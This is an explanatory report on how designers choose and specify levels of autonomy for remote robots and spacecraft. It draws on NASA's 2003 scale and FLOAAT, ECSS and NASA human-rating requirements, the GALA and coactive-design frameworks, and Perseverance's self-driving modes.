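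Familiarity also matters. One program rated possible landing sites with a single number, which users had to compare with 1. This was unfamiliar to them, and they ultimately did not trust it.

The cost/benefit half of the form covers the length of the software, the time needed to write and check it, the work it would save, and the time available for the function. Boring jobs score higher, because people watching for a number to cross a threshold tend to make more mistakes. A shorter available time raises the limit, since launch and re-entry can require decisions within milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond.

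A "high" answer points towards more autonomy on some questions and less on others. The engineers designed the form this way so that people would find it harder to steer their answers towards the result they already want.

The lower of the two limits sets the level. If trust sets the lower limit, the team can build the function at that level or try to raise the limit through test projects and training. If cost and benefit set the lower limit, the team can look for ways to make the function cheaper or more useful.

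### Scores for 137 functions

Proud and colleagues scored 137 functions of the flight software, from monitoring the vehicle before launch to choosing a landing site. The scores ranged from 2.88, for diagnosing the effects of a degraded system in orbit, to 6.87, for commanding the secondary engines during ascent. No function reached level 7, which supports their view that complete autonomy is often impractical and that the word "autonomous" is dangerous because people take it to mean that the computer does everything.

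Functions used during ascent had the highest average autonomy level, about 5.5, compared with 4.2 for those used in orbit. Proud and colleagues attribute this to the lack of time during ascent, which seems reasonable.

They also report that the decide functions tended to be the least autonomous, and explain that NASA has always had people make most of the decisions, so automating them requires the largest increase in trust. Their scores only partly support that ranking. Decide functions averaged 4.6, below orient functions at 5.0 and act functions at 5.5, but observe functions averaged only 4.0. The explanation also doesn't fit every phase of flight. Trust was the lower limit for all six decide functions during ascent, but cost and benefit were the lower limit for 11 of the 12 in orbit, so more trust would not have raised the level of those 11.

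Of the 30 observe functions, 29 had a trust limit of exactly 4.00, whether the job was to load data about the planet or to watch for a reason to abort on the launch pad. People are unlikely to trust a computer equally with both jobs, so this part of the form probably did not capture differences between observe functions.

Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scoring. Nobody had checked that a 5 from the form corresponded to level 5 on the scale, so the scores could show only that one function should be more autonomous than another. They also found that a person's background could affect their answers. They recommended averaging several people's results, and thought that the right mix of backgrounds probably mattered more than the number of people.

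### Adding a floor

The method has another weakness for robots that nobody can reach in time. The time available affects only the cost/benefit limit, and the method always uses the lower limit. If people distrust a function, the recommended level can therefore require a person to approve each action, even when nobody could respond before the robot is lost.

Designers can fix this by adding the required level, which follows from comparing delay with harm, as a floor:

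desired level = the lower of the trust limit and the cost/benefit limit, as long as this is not below the required level.

The table applies the rule to the previous section's untethered submersible, which is looking for a leak 6,000 metres down. All the scores are invented and are whole numbers for simplicity.

| Function | Class | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Floor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
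| Collecting sonar data and pictures | Observe | 7 | 6 | 5 | Level 6 |
| Judging whether a photograph shows a leak | Orient | 3 | 6 | 1 | Level 3 |
| Choosing where to search next | Decide | 5 | 4 | 1 | Level 4 |
| Climbing to avoid a rock | Act | 4 | 7 | 6 | No acceptable level |

The first function needs at least level 5 because the acoustic link is too slow to send all the data, so the vehicle has to filter them. The next two functions, judging photographs and choosing where to search, need only level 1, since the vehicle can hover while someone on the ship decides. The level chosen for judging photographs depends on how much the operators trust the vehicle. They would accept level 5 for choosing where to search, but the extra software is not worth its cost.

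The last function's timing requires a higher level than its operators trust. The rock is 10 seconds away and a person needs 13 seconds to respond, so neither an approval nor a veto could arrive in time. The lowest level that needs neither is 6. But the sonar sometimes mistakes a shoal of fish for a rock, and each unnecessary climb makes the vehicle lose sight of the pipeline. The operators want to be able to veto a climb before it happens, so their trust limit is 4.

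The designers can test the vehicle more, perhaps in shallow water over rocks whose positions they know, and improve the sonar until the operators would accept level 6. If the tests show that the operators were right, the trust limit should stay where it is.

The second option is to change the mission by halving the vehicle's speed. The vehicle then takes 20 seconds to reach the rock, which gives a veto time to arrive and lowers the minimum level to 3. The vehicle can now work at level 4, though the search takes about twice as long. Level 4 is also safer than level 3 here, because if the link fails, the vehicle receives no veto and climbs, whereas at level 3 it would hit the rock while waiting for approval.

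Finally, the owner has the authority to accept a known risk and send the vehicle at level 6 anyway, as the owner of Autosub3 accepted an estimated chance of losing it. That decision does not make the operators trust the vehicle.

The floor can also be higher than the cost/benefit limit. One of the five space professionals whom Smith, Mott and Williams (2024) interviewed for *Robot, Take the Joystick* said that autonomy usually costs more to develop than it saves, but is sometimes unavoidable. In that case, designers have to add the function's cost to the mission's and decide whether the whole mission is still worth it.

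### Testing the tool's recommendations

NASA later developed the method into the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, or FLOAAT. The eight-level scale still rates how work is divided between people and computers, which FLOAAT calls "automation". A new five-level scale rates how much the spacecraft does without help from the ground, which FLOAAT calls "autonomy". By these definitions, a spacecraft whose crew does everything by hand is highly autonomous but not automated.

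Jeremy Hart, one of the three engineers who developed the 2003 method, tested some of FLOAAT's recommendations in a master's thesis at Texas A&M University. *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007) started from a 2005 study in which NASA used FLOAAT to write 21 requirements for the Crew Exploration Vehicle, a planned successor to the Shuttle. Hart chose two decide functions that flight controllers performed at level 2 for the Shuttle and for which FLOAAT recommended level 4. He built a prototype of each using fuzzy logic, a way of programming rules that contain approximate terms.

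The first prototype works out how long a crew can delay an engine burn on the way to the space station. A late burn uses more propellant and changes the spacecraft's path, which must not come within 4 nautical miles of the station. Flight controllers used to find the longest safe delay by running a program repeatedly with different values. The prototype does these runs itself, compares two ways of making the late burn and recommends one. Its answers were more precise than those from the existing method, and a person could check the data behind them. Hart judged that it had reached level 4 and could probably go higher once people trusted it.

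The second function is deciding whether to postpone the burn that puts the spacecraft on course to intercept the station. The prototype rates how serious an error in the predicted position is, out of 10. But a person first has to estimate how good the navigation data are, and this estimate strongly affects the rating. With very poor data, even a position at the centre of the permitted area scored about 8. A person also has to decide what to do about the rating, which depends partly on whether the crew is busy dealing with a fault. Hart concluded that the function as a whole was still at level 2, although one part had reached level 4.

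Feedback on this prototype also showed that flight controllers tolerated larger errors in practice than its rules allowed. Designers who work only from written procedures may therefore automate a job to stricter standards than people apply when they do it.

Hart called the recommended levels "reasonably accurate". That seems generous, since only one of the two prototypes fully reached its level, and he had chosen functions with detailed written rules, which are easier to automate than most. Building a function at level 4 also shows only that level 4 is possible. To show that it is the best choice, he would have had to compare it with level 3 or 5 and measure how well people worked with each. The other prototype's failure to fully reach its level is probably his most useful finding, because it exposed something FLOAAT had missed. He recommended that future versions take account of functions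 that depend on subjective judgement.

### The scale in 2026

Designers still use the 2003 scale. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) names each of its levels so that engineers, commanders and policy-makers can discuss them more easily. Level 4 is "task delegation", level 6 is "goal delegation" and level 8 is "mission delegation". It also describes the person as in the loop (taking an active part) at levels 1 to 4, on the loop (watching and able to intervene) at levels 5 to 7, and out of the loop at level 8.

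The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, designed two control interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, one at level 4 and one at level 6. Two naval experts tried them in a scenario that began calmly and ended with an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so the team designed a third interface that mixed them and showed it to two more experts. In the mixed design, the computer gathers and interprets information at level 6 and ranks possible actions at level 4. It carries out routine manoeuvres at level 6 but uses level 4 for anything critical to safety.

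The experts preferred different levels for different steps, which is how Proud and colleagues meant designers to use the scale. But there were only four of them, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully evaluated the benefits they expect from the mixed design.

The design also shows that designers can name a level without making clear what it means. Van Tuijn and colleagues write in one place that the boats take safety-critical actions only after a person approves, and in another that the boats may also go ahead when the time for a veto runs out. These are levels 3 and 4 on the original scale, and the difference matters if a distracted operator does not answer. In the case of the submersible and the rock, acting without an answer was safer, but it may well be more dangerous for an armed or fast-moving boat.

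### Starting from what the robot can do

Other researchers give designers questions to think through and no score. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, propose five:

1. What is the robot's task?
2. Which parts of the task should the robot do?
3. How well can it do them?
4. What level of autonomy does this amount to?
5. How will that level affect the people who work with the robot, including their trust and situation awareness?

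The level comes fourth, so it describes choices the designers have already made. Their answer to the fifth question may then lead them to change those choices.

Beyerer and colleagues (2021) adapt this approach into six questions in *Kompetent im Einsatz*, a German white paper on robots in space, the deep sea and disaster areas. They distinguish how independently the robot can do each part of the task from how independently it may do it under ethical, legal and insurance rules, which is the distinction between ability and authority. They also want designers to decide how people will stay involved, which interface would suit them best, and what the robot may learn during the job.

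Their general principle, in the English summary *Competent in use*, is "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary". They argue that a more independent robot keeps more people out of danger and needs less of its operator's attention, so one person can use several robots at once. The NASA method does not favour autonomy in this way. Proud and colleagues would leave a job to a person who could do it more cheaply from a safe place, even if a robot could do it alone.

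In the white paper's model, the right level depends on the robot's competence, which can change during a mission. A rescue robot may explore open, flat ground with almost no help. When it reaches collapsed buildings, it becomes less competent, so its level of autonomy falls and its operator helps more. Even a robot that is good at exploring may get stuck, and then someone has to steer it out. If it finds several injured people and cannot carry them all, it should report this at once and let the people in charge choose whom to rescue first.

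The model is hard to apply when the robot's competence and its radio link fail together. Rubble, for example, makes it harder for a robot to find its way and also blocks radio signals. The robot's low competence is then a reason to give it less authority, while the lack of contact is a reason to give it more. Beyerer and colleagues recognise part of this problem, accepting that when the link is too slow or narrow for useful help, it may be better to keep the robot's autonomy high even if a person would be more competent.

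That answer works only if the robot can do something useful alone. Designers may do better to give it a simpler job when it loses the signal, such as going back the way it came until the signal returns. A robot that cannot find a new route through rubble may still be able to retrace an old one.

The robot would also need to assess its own competence. The white paper proposes that it continually estimate its chance of success from the difficulty of the task, its own condition and the rules it has to follow, and request help when the estimate is too low. In 2021, robots in these environments could not yet do this, so people had to judge from experience.

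### How space companies choose

In November 2023, Smith and colleagues interviewed five people, each from a different company. Most were managers or executives who had worked as engineers, and only one had operated spacecraft. They show what people in the industry take into account, but five interviews are too few to show how common a view is.

Some of the reasons participants gave are technical. Long delays, slow data links and large fleets are reasons for more autonomy. One participant described a mission with a delay of an hour or more, in which each operation lasts only a few minutes. Computers built for space limit autonomy because they are not powerful enough to run the most demanding software. Several participants also planned to start a new kind of robot at a low level and raise the level after enough testing in space. The first mission would supply data for the software of later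 ones. This is only possible if the early missions can work safely at the lower level.

The participants disagreed about whether autonomy was worth its cost. One complained that with autonomy "you're spending $100 to save a nickel", and some thought it was not worth developing for a robot that would fly only once. Others expected it to save money over many missions, partly because a company would otherwise have to train and pay staff it rarely needed. Both views can be right if the answer depends on the number of missions, but a cost/benefit limit calculated for a single mission would miss the later savings.

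The answers about trust raise a harder problem for the NASA method, which treats a low trust limit as a reason to give people more control. One company let people abort its spacecraft's operations to increase trust in the system, although a participant said an abort at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at higher risk. On another mission, the team gave astronauts tasks that did not need a person, so that they would feel involved. Some participants trusted the operators less than the software, and one did not want them "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant."

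Designers therefore need to know why a trust limit is low. If nobody has tested the function properly, caution is sensible, and more testing may help. If the function works well but people are not used to it, a lower level of autonomy could make the mission more dangerous, and designers should focus on training and demonstrations. The two cases are hard to tell apart before people have worked with the robot. One participant described the industry's reluctance as "a perception problem, not a technology one", while another thought many people in the space community had "a false sense of security" about autonomy.

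## Should a requirement name a level of autonomy at all?

Once designers have chosen a level of autonomy for each function, they have to write it into requirements that bind the people who build and test the robot. A number from a scale may not be enough for the supplier to know what to build or for the customer to check the result.

### Levels in the European space standard

*Space segment operability* (2025), a standard for uncrewed spacecraft, defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission when nothing has gone wrong. It comes from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry to write common engineering standards.

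| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission | What it needs on board |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Mainly under real-time control from the ground | A few stored commands for safety |
| E2 | It follows a plan that people on the ground wrote in advance | A scheduler that stores commands and releases them later |
| E3 | It adapts its operations to events | Procedures that an event can start |
| E4 | It works towards goals | Software that can re-plan the mission |

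An E2 spacecraft is automated. An E3 spacecraft may be little more than automated if it only starts a stored procedure when a reading crosses a threshold. Only E4 clearly needs autonomy, because the spacecraft has to make a new plan. Two further levels cover data storage. At D1 the spacecraft can store essential data after a fault or a loss of contact, and at D2 it can store all its data.

None of these levels is a requirement. ECSS writes each requirement as a numbered sentence containing the word "shall", and the clauses that define the levels contain no such sentences. Those clauses list levels that "can be identified" and refer to other clauses for the requirements on schedules, procedures and storage. An agency that wants an E3 spacecraft still has to pick out the requirements that apply to that spacecraft.

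The previous edition, ECSS (2008), also had two levels for handling faults. An F1 spacecraft could detect a fault, report it, isolate the failed part and put itself in a safe state. An F2 spacecraft could also return to normal work by itself. These levels had some effect on what was required, because the recovery requirements applied only to F2. ECSS dropped both levels in October 2025 and now covers faults only with "shall" sentences.

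The new sentences divide authority in a way that neither F1 nor F2 describes well. The spacecraft enters safe mode by itself, and the ground can interrupt that entry only with high-priority commands sent straight to the hardware. People on the ground control the recovery, but when they order the return to normal work, the spacecraft completes it without further help. It also deals with smaller faults by itself and carries on, so it behaves like F2 after a small fault and like F1 after a serious one.

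People on the ground can switch each autonomous function on or off separately. If they switch one off during normal operations, it must stay off until they switch it on again, even if the spacecraft changes mode. As a last resort, they can stop the spacecraft from entering safe mode by itself, but ECSS requires a safeguard against doing this by accident, such as two separate commands.

Other sentences set out what operators on the ground must be told. A fault report must include all the information needed to analyse the failure, such as when it happened, which reading went out of limits and what equipment the spacecraft switched. The software must not resend the report each time it detects the same fault, which presumably saves operators from searching through hundreds of copies.

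ECSS leaves the times blank for each mission to fill in. One blank is the number of days the spacecraft must survive in safe mode without contact. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends at least ten days more than the longest period in which the Sun blocks the link. Another is the shortest time the ground can be given to respond. Filling in these blanks turns the comparison of delay with harm into a requirement, because the designers promise the operators a certain number of hours to respond and the spacecraft has to handle problems alone for that long.

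### NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft

*Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) does not use levels of autonomy. Human rating is the certification that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. One rule requires "autonomous operation" of every function whose loss would be catastrophic. "Autonomous" here means independent of Earth, as it does in FLOAAT, so the rule would allow the crew to perform all these functions by hand.

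NASA's *HR-39*, a page of software guidance on the same rule, says the spacecraft should be able to make itself safe without help from the crew either, in case they are absent or incapacitated. A spacecraft with hand-operated valves could therefore meet the definition but not the guidance. Because NASA reads the same word in two ways, a supplier can't reasonably be expected to know which meaning applies.

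*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), which sets out NASA's rules for systems that take crews beyond low Earth orbit, is more careful. It uses the phrase "autonomous-from-Earth", and states separately when a spacecraft must also manage without its crew. For example, once a crew has begun its ascent from the Moon, the spacecraft must be able to finish the manoeuvre "without crew assistance or external communication", because the crew may be unable to give commands quickly enough, or the forces of the ascent may briefly incapacitate them. They can still override the manoeuvre if they are able. Every "shall" in the document also needs a method of verification.

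Both sets of rules let the crew override high-level software, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. During launch, the spacecraft has to start an abort automatically if it detects that a catastrophic failure is coming. The crew and the ground can each start one too, since they probably have more data than the abort system. The spacecraft, the crew and the ground therefore all have authority over the abort, which is hard to express as a single level of autonomy.

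The rules also cover what the crew needs to use its authority. In NASA's view, a crew that can only choose among options offered by the guidance software does not have manual control. NASA adds that nobody can fly a spacecraft safely by hand without tools such as displays, video or windows, and that engineers must test these in a cockpit.

The rule most relevant to remote robots concerns an uncrewed spacecraft approaching a crewed one. The crew must be able to follow the uncrewed craft's path and, at a minimum, order it to hold, continue or break away. This rule is a good model for other robots because it specifies the information and commands that people need and lets designers choose the software.

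### Autonomy and the consequences of failure

A level of autonomy describes how much a robot does on its own, but not what happens if it makes a mistake. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States put these two on separate axes, which gives four regions.

| | AI informs or assists people's decisions | AI acts, with people supervising or barely involved |
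|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could seriously affect safety or security | Region 3 | Region 4 |

An AI system that helps engineers design or maintain safety equipment could be in region 3, while one that optimises the control and protection of a reactor could be in region 4. The regions differ in whether people have time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. They do in region 3 but may not in region 4, where either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm when it fails.

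It can be hard to tell how much a failure matters. The regulators describe a seemingly harmless AI system that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends which jobs to cut. With less maintenance, the turbine could shut down more often without good reason. Each time, the reactor could shut down too, putting unnecessary demands on its safety systems.

The three regulators stress that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that the chart does not quantify risk. A rough scale of autonomy is enough here because it only helps people decide how closely to examine a system. Someone who has to build the system needs much more detail.

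### The case against levels

The US Defense Science Board reached a harsher conclusion in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The Board wanted designers to state which judgements they had given to people and which to computers, and to let that division change between phases of a mission and between ranks of command. The scores that NASA engineers gave to 137 functions in 2003 partly meet these aims, but they leave out how people and computers help each other.

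Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues study teamwork between people and machines. In *Coactive design* (2014), they argue that designers should start from interdependence, the ways in which a person and a machine rely on each other during a job. Their main complaint about levels of autonomy is that a level records who does a step, but not what that person or machine needs from the other, or how the other could help if the step went badly.

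In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) want to keep using levels but list several other weaknesses of existing scales. Even experts can disagree about which level a function has, and a high level can create supervisory work that nobody planned for.

### Opening a valve in a damaged plant

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues propose a table instead of a level. Designers divide the job into steps and assess whether one party, the person or the robot, could do each step reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all. They then ask whether the other party could make the step faster or more reliable, whether its help is essential, or whether it cannot help. They repeat this for other arrangements, such as having the person do the step and the robot assist.

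The answers show what the interface has to provide. The two parties may need to observe each other's condition and progress, predict what the other will do next, and direct each other by giving orders, advice or warnings.

Suppose a robot has to open a valve to release pressure from a tank after an explosion. Its operator, in a control room, has the plant's drawings and a working pressure gauge, but the radio link sometimes fails. The invented entries below show the arrangement in which the robot does as much as it can.

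| Step | Can the robot do it? | Can the operator help? | What they must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the valve | Yes, but it may slip on debris | Yes, by spotting loose debris | The operator sees the camera picture and the planned route, and can change the route |
| Find the right valve | Only in part: it can find wheels but not tell them apart | Essential, because the operator has the drawings | The operator sees each wheel and marks the right one for the robot |
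| Grip the wheel | Yes, but not reliably | Yes, by correcting the grip | The operator sees the planned grip before the hand closes, and can move it |
| Turn the wheel | Yes, unless it sticks | Essential if it sticks | The operator sees the force and the number of turns, knows when the robot will give up, and can stop or reverse it |
| Check that the valve is open | Only in part: it can count turns | Essential, because the operator has the gauge | The operator sees the number of turns and tells the robot whether the pressure has fallen |

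The fourth step depends on both the robot and the operator in a way that a level of autonomy may not show. If the wheel sticks, it may be rusty or already fully open, or the robot may be turning it the wrong way. Working out which requires both the force on the wheel, which only the robot can measure, and the type of valve, which only the operator can look up.

A designer could reasonably put this step at level 6 on NASA's 2003 scale, where the computer acts and informs a person, who can override it afterwards. The supplier could then build a robot that reports "turning wheel" and never sends the force reading. The robot would meet the requirement, but its operator couldn't help if the wheel stuck.

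A more capable robot would remove only some of this dependence. A better hand might make the third step reliable, but the robot would still need the operator for the fifth, because the gauge is in the control room. The designers could send the gauge reading to the robot, which would change what the robot and the operator need from each other without making the robot cleverer.

The table also helps to compare arrangements. If the operator turned the wheel by remote control, the robot could assist by limiting the force. But the operator would lose control whenever the link failed, so it is probably better for the robot to turn it.

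This analysis takes a lot of work. For NASA's 137 functions, a table of what each of two parties must observe, predict and direct would need 822 entries for a single arrangement. The ratings are also judgements, just as levels are. Designers may therefore want to use a rough scale first, and save this analysis for the functions where a failure would matter most or where the two parties clearly need each other.

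### The defenders' reply

David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, defended levels in a 2018 article. According to Ruscio and colleagues, he argued that it is hard to see what a person and a computer depend on each other for without first considering what each is doing. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued against levels in the same issue of the journal, in an article with a subtitle about why researchers "might consider throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

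Kaber is right about the order of the work, and the valve table itself begins with who can do each step. But this supports only dividing up a job, which critics of levels also do. It does not show that the division has to be expressed as a number.

Ruscio and colleagues, of Airbus Defence and Space, think designers need better scales. Their GALA framework keeps the four stages of the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues and gives each stage six levels, from 0 for no support to 5 for fully automated. Each number has the same general meaning at every stage, unlike on NASA's 2003 scale. A decision tree helps designers pick the level.

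GALA also improves on scales that describe only the machine, because its levels include some of the operator's duties. At level 2 for acting, the machine carries out the whole action, but the operator must always be ready to step in immediately. At level 3, the operator must step in within a reasonable time when the machine asks. At level 4, the operator can watch and interrupt, and at level 5 can do neither. For decisions, level 3 requires adequate time for a veto, and GALA advises designers to specify what the machine will do after one.

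Ruscio and colleagues apply the framework to a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order. They rate the tool 3 for gathering information, 5 for analysing it, 2 for decisions and 0 for actions, because the controller still gives each crew its instructions. In heavy traffic, the ratings for decisions and actions could rise to 3 and 4.

Two engineers could easily disagree about whether the analysis rated level 5 in this example belongs at that level. GALA describes level 5 as "completely decoupled from human", yet the controller receives the results of the analysis and uses them. In 2024, the Airbus team was still validating the framework and planned to collect data on how well it predicts performance.

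Even if GALA works as intended, it does not settle the hardest parts of a requirement. It could help the designers of the valve robot discuss them, but a supplier needs answers. The designers still have to decide how many seconds count as "adequate time". They also have to deal with the radio link, since an operator cannot interrupt the robot "at any time" if the link sometimes fails.

### One requirement, written twice

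Engineers can write requirements precisely enough for software to check them while a robot works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with exact rules about time. These included choosing where to grasp the debris, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. When the engineers deliberately introduced faults, monitoring software detected them. Tests on a physical arm revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

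The requirement for turning the valve wheel could be very short:

> The robot shall turn the valve wheel at level 4.

At level 4 of NASA's 2003 scale, a robot acts unless a person vetoes the action within a fixed time. The robot would still be at level 4 if its supplier set that time to two seconds, showed the operator only a countdown, and treated a broken link as consent.

The same requirement can instead state what the robot may do on its own, under what conditions, and what information it must report to the operator. The numbers here are invented.

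> 1. Before it turns the wheel, the robot shall show the operator a current picture of the valve, the direction in which it will turn the wheel and the number of turns it will make.
> 2. The robot may start 15 seconds later if the link has worked throughout that time and the operator has not sent a veto. If the link has failed, the robot shall wait for it to return and repeat step 1.
> 3. The robot shall stop within half a second if the operator orders it to, if the force on the wheel exceeds 200 newtons, or if the link has been down for 5 seconds. It shall start again only when the operator orders it to.
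> 4. While it turns the wheel, the robot shall send the operator the force and the number of completed turns at least once a second. If it stops by itself, it shall report the reason within 2 seconds, or within 2 seconds of the link's return.

Engineers can test all of this on a spare valve. They can cut the link after ten seconds to check that the robot does not start, and jam the wheel to check that it stops and reports the force. They also need to find out whether 15 seconds is long enough for an operator to notice that the robot has the wrong valve. If operators in a trial need 25 seconds, the designers have to change the requirement, although the level of autonomy stays at 4.

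Writing the longer version also means deciding what the robot should do if the link fails halfway through. Stopping is sensible only if a half-open valve is safe to leave. If it isn't, the robot needs the authority to finish the job without its operator, and the third sentence has to include that authority.

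## What do people still decide for the Perseverance rover?

NASA's Perseverance rover has been driving on Mars since February 2021 and steers itself for most of the distance. People still choose where it goes, which ground it must avoid and how much risk it may take. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the rover for NASA, and its engineers have described in detail how they and the rover divide the driving.

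### One day of driving

The signal delay rules out steering the rover by joystick, so engineers called rover planners send it a plan for the Martian day, or sol, and see the results afterwards. To prepare a long drive, they draw waypoints for the rover to follow on pictures taken from orbit, along with "keep-in" zones where the ground looks safe and "keep-out" zones where it may be unsafe (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*).

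Keep-out zones are especially important for sand. The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, recognises large rocks and steep slopes by their shape, but according to NASA it does not detect sand on its own. A person has to find the sand and mark it on the rover's map.

The rover chooses its own path between waypoints. It builds a height map from pairs of camera pictures and considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of its position. It ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slower collision check on only the best few. It has to limit these checks because its processor is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

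The rover also measures how far it has moved by tracking features on the ground from one picture to the next, a method called visual odometry. If its wheels have turned far enough to cover a metre but the pictures show it moved only 40 centimetres, it has slipped by 60 per cent. Planners set how much it can slip before it must stop.

Small errors in the rover's estimate of its position add up as it drives. The software allows for them by gradually enlarging the keep-out zones and shrinking the safe areas. This can eventually leave no path that looks safe, which ends the drive. More often, the drive ends because the rover runs out of time. The software records this as a fault, although the rover has driven for as long as its planners allowed.

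The rover drove 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, its record for a single sol, in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). It chose its own path for 403 of those metres. But Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give much of the credit to the operations team. The engineers had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm enough. They used the tilt of the ground to work out how late it could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras. They also timed a check of its orientation, which relies on the Sun's position, so that the rover would not have to stop and wait.

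Since October 2023, software on the rover called the On Board Planner has also adjusted the schedule when an activity takes more or less time than expected (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Before that, people fixed the time of each activity in advance. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026).

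### The four drive modes

Perseverance has four drive modes, which differ in what the rover may do about hazards. The table gives the totals that Maimone and colleagues report up to sol 1710 (11 December 2025).

| Mode | What the rover does about hazards | Distance | Share of driving | Longest in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the ground and steers round hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 403 m |
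| GUARDED | Maps the ground and stops if there is a hazard in its path | 257 m | 0.6% | 39 m |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers round keep-out zones but does not look for other hazards | 0 m | 0% | (never used) |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any map it makes on the way | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 93 m |

The shares are percentages of the 42.3 kilometres that planners had commanded by then, and they add up to slightly less than 100 per cent. The official odometer reading is lower, and passed 42.195 kilometres, the length of a marathon, only in June 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026).

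The rover can recognise hazards equally well in GUARDED and AVOID_ALL drives, but in GUARDED it must stop at a hazard and wait for people, while in AVOID_ALL it may go round the hazard. Even in an UNGUARDED drive, the rover checks its own tilt eight times a second and stops if it leans too far.

Perseverance could safely wait for people to plan every path, but the operations team often lets it choose its own because this takes almost no extra time. On average, it covered 93 metres an hour when choosing its own path (AVOID_ALL) and 82 when following a planned one (UNGUARDED), though the two modes were used on different ground. It can also go much further in a Martian day when it chooses its own path, because planners can safely lay out an exact path only over ground they can see well. In this report's terms, the desired level of autonomy for choosing a path is well above the required level.

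### Is it 75 or 90 per cent autonomous?

Maimone and colleagues write that the rover did over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, but their own table gives only 75 per cent for AVOID_ALL. The earlier paper by Verma and colleagues explains the difference, because it splits UNGUARDED driving into smaller groups. Up to sol 1265, the count was:

75.08% (AVOID_ALL) + 0.61% (GUARDED) + 15.31% (UNGUARDED, with mapping switched on) = 91.0%

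In the last group of drives, the rover mapped the ground but still followed the path from Earth. The larger figure is therefore how much of the way the rover examined the ground ahead, and the smaller one, 75 per cent, is how much of the way it could choose its own path. The smaller figure is the better measure of who decides, though even then the rover was choosing its path between waypoints that people had placed.

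News reports often leave out this detail. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) is more careful, reporting that the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026 and had used AutoNav "to assess the terrain ahead" for more than 90 per cent of the distance.

Perseverance had done about 90 per cent of its driving autonomously by October 2024, compared with only about 6.2 per cent for the older rover Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum. The magazine takes Curiosity's figure from a paper by the developers of Perseverance's navigation software, but does not explain how they calculated it. If they included only driving in which Curiosity could choose its own path, the comparable figure for Perseverance is about 75 per cent, still far above Curiosity's.

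Curiosity's share is low partly because its operators limited how much they let it drive itself. Small, sharp rocks were making holes in its wheels, and its version of AutoNav did not avoid them, as an engineer explained in I-Connect007's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes the Wheel'*. Curiosity also gained less from autonomy because it had to stop to work out its path, whereas Perseverance can plan while its wheels are turning. In 2021 NASA put Curiosity's speed at about 20 metres an hour and said Perseverance could reach up to 120.

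The team's priorities also affect how much of its driving the rover does autonomously. In March 2022 the scientists wanted to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometres away, so the team put autonomous driving first and kept scientific work to a minimum (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). That month the rover did 95 per cent of its driving autonomously.

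### Changing the limits without changing the mode

In March 2024 the rover entered rough ground near a dry river valley, where AutoNav repeatedly failed to find a path. AutoNav's share of the driving fell to almost nothing for two months, and planners went back to driving only as far as they could see. Their 35 drives averaged 43 metres a sol, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives.

Part of the problem was a limit that people had set. AutoNav could not plan a path over ground that tilted more than 16 degrees, a figure based on how badly a test version of Curiosity had performed in pure sand. The team raised the limit to 20 degrees in April 2024. In August, when the rover began to climb the crater rim, the team ran thousands of simulated drives and raised the limit again, to 24 degrees. A separate limit, which stops the rover if it actually tilts more than 25 degrees, stayed the same.

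The rover was still in AVOID_ALL mode, but it could now drive on slopes it previously had to avoid. A requirement that named only the mode would not have shown this change in what the rover was allowed to do.

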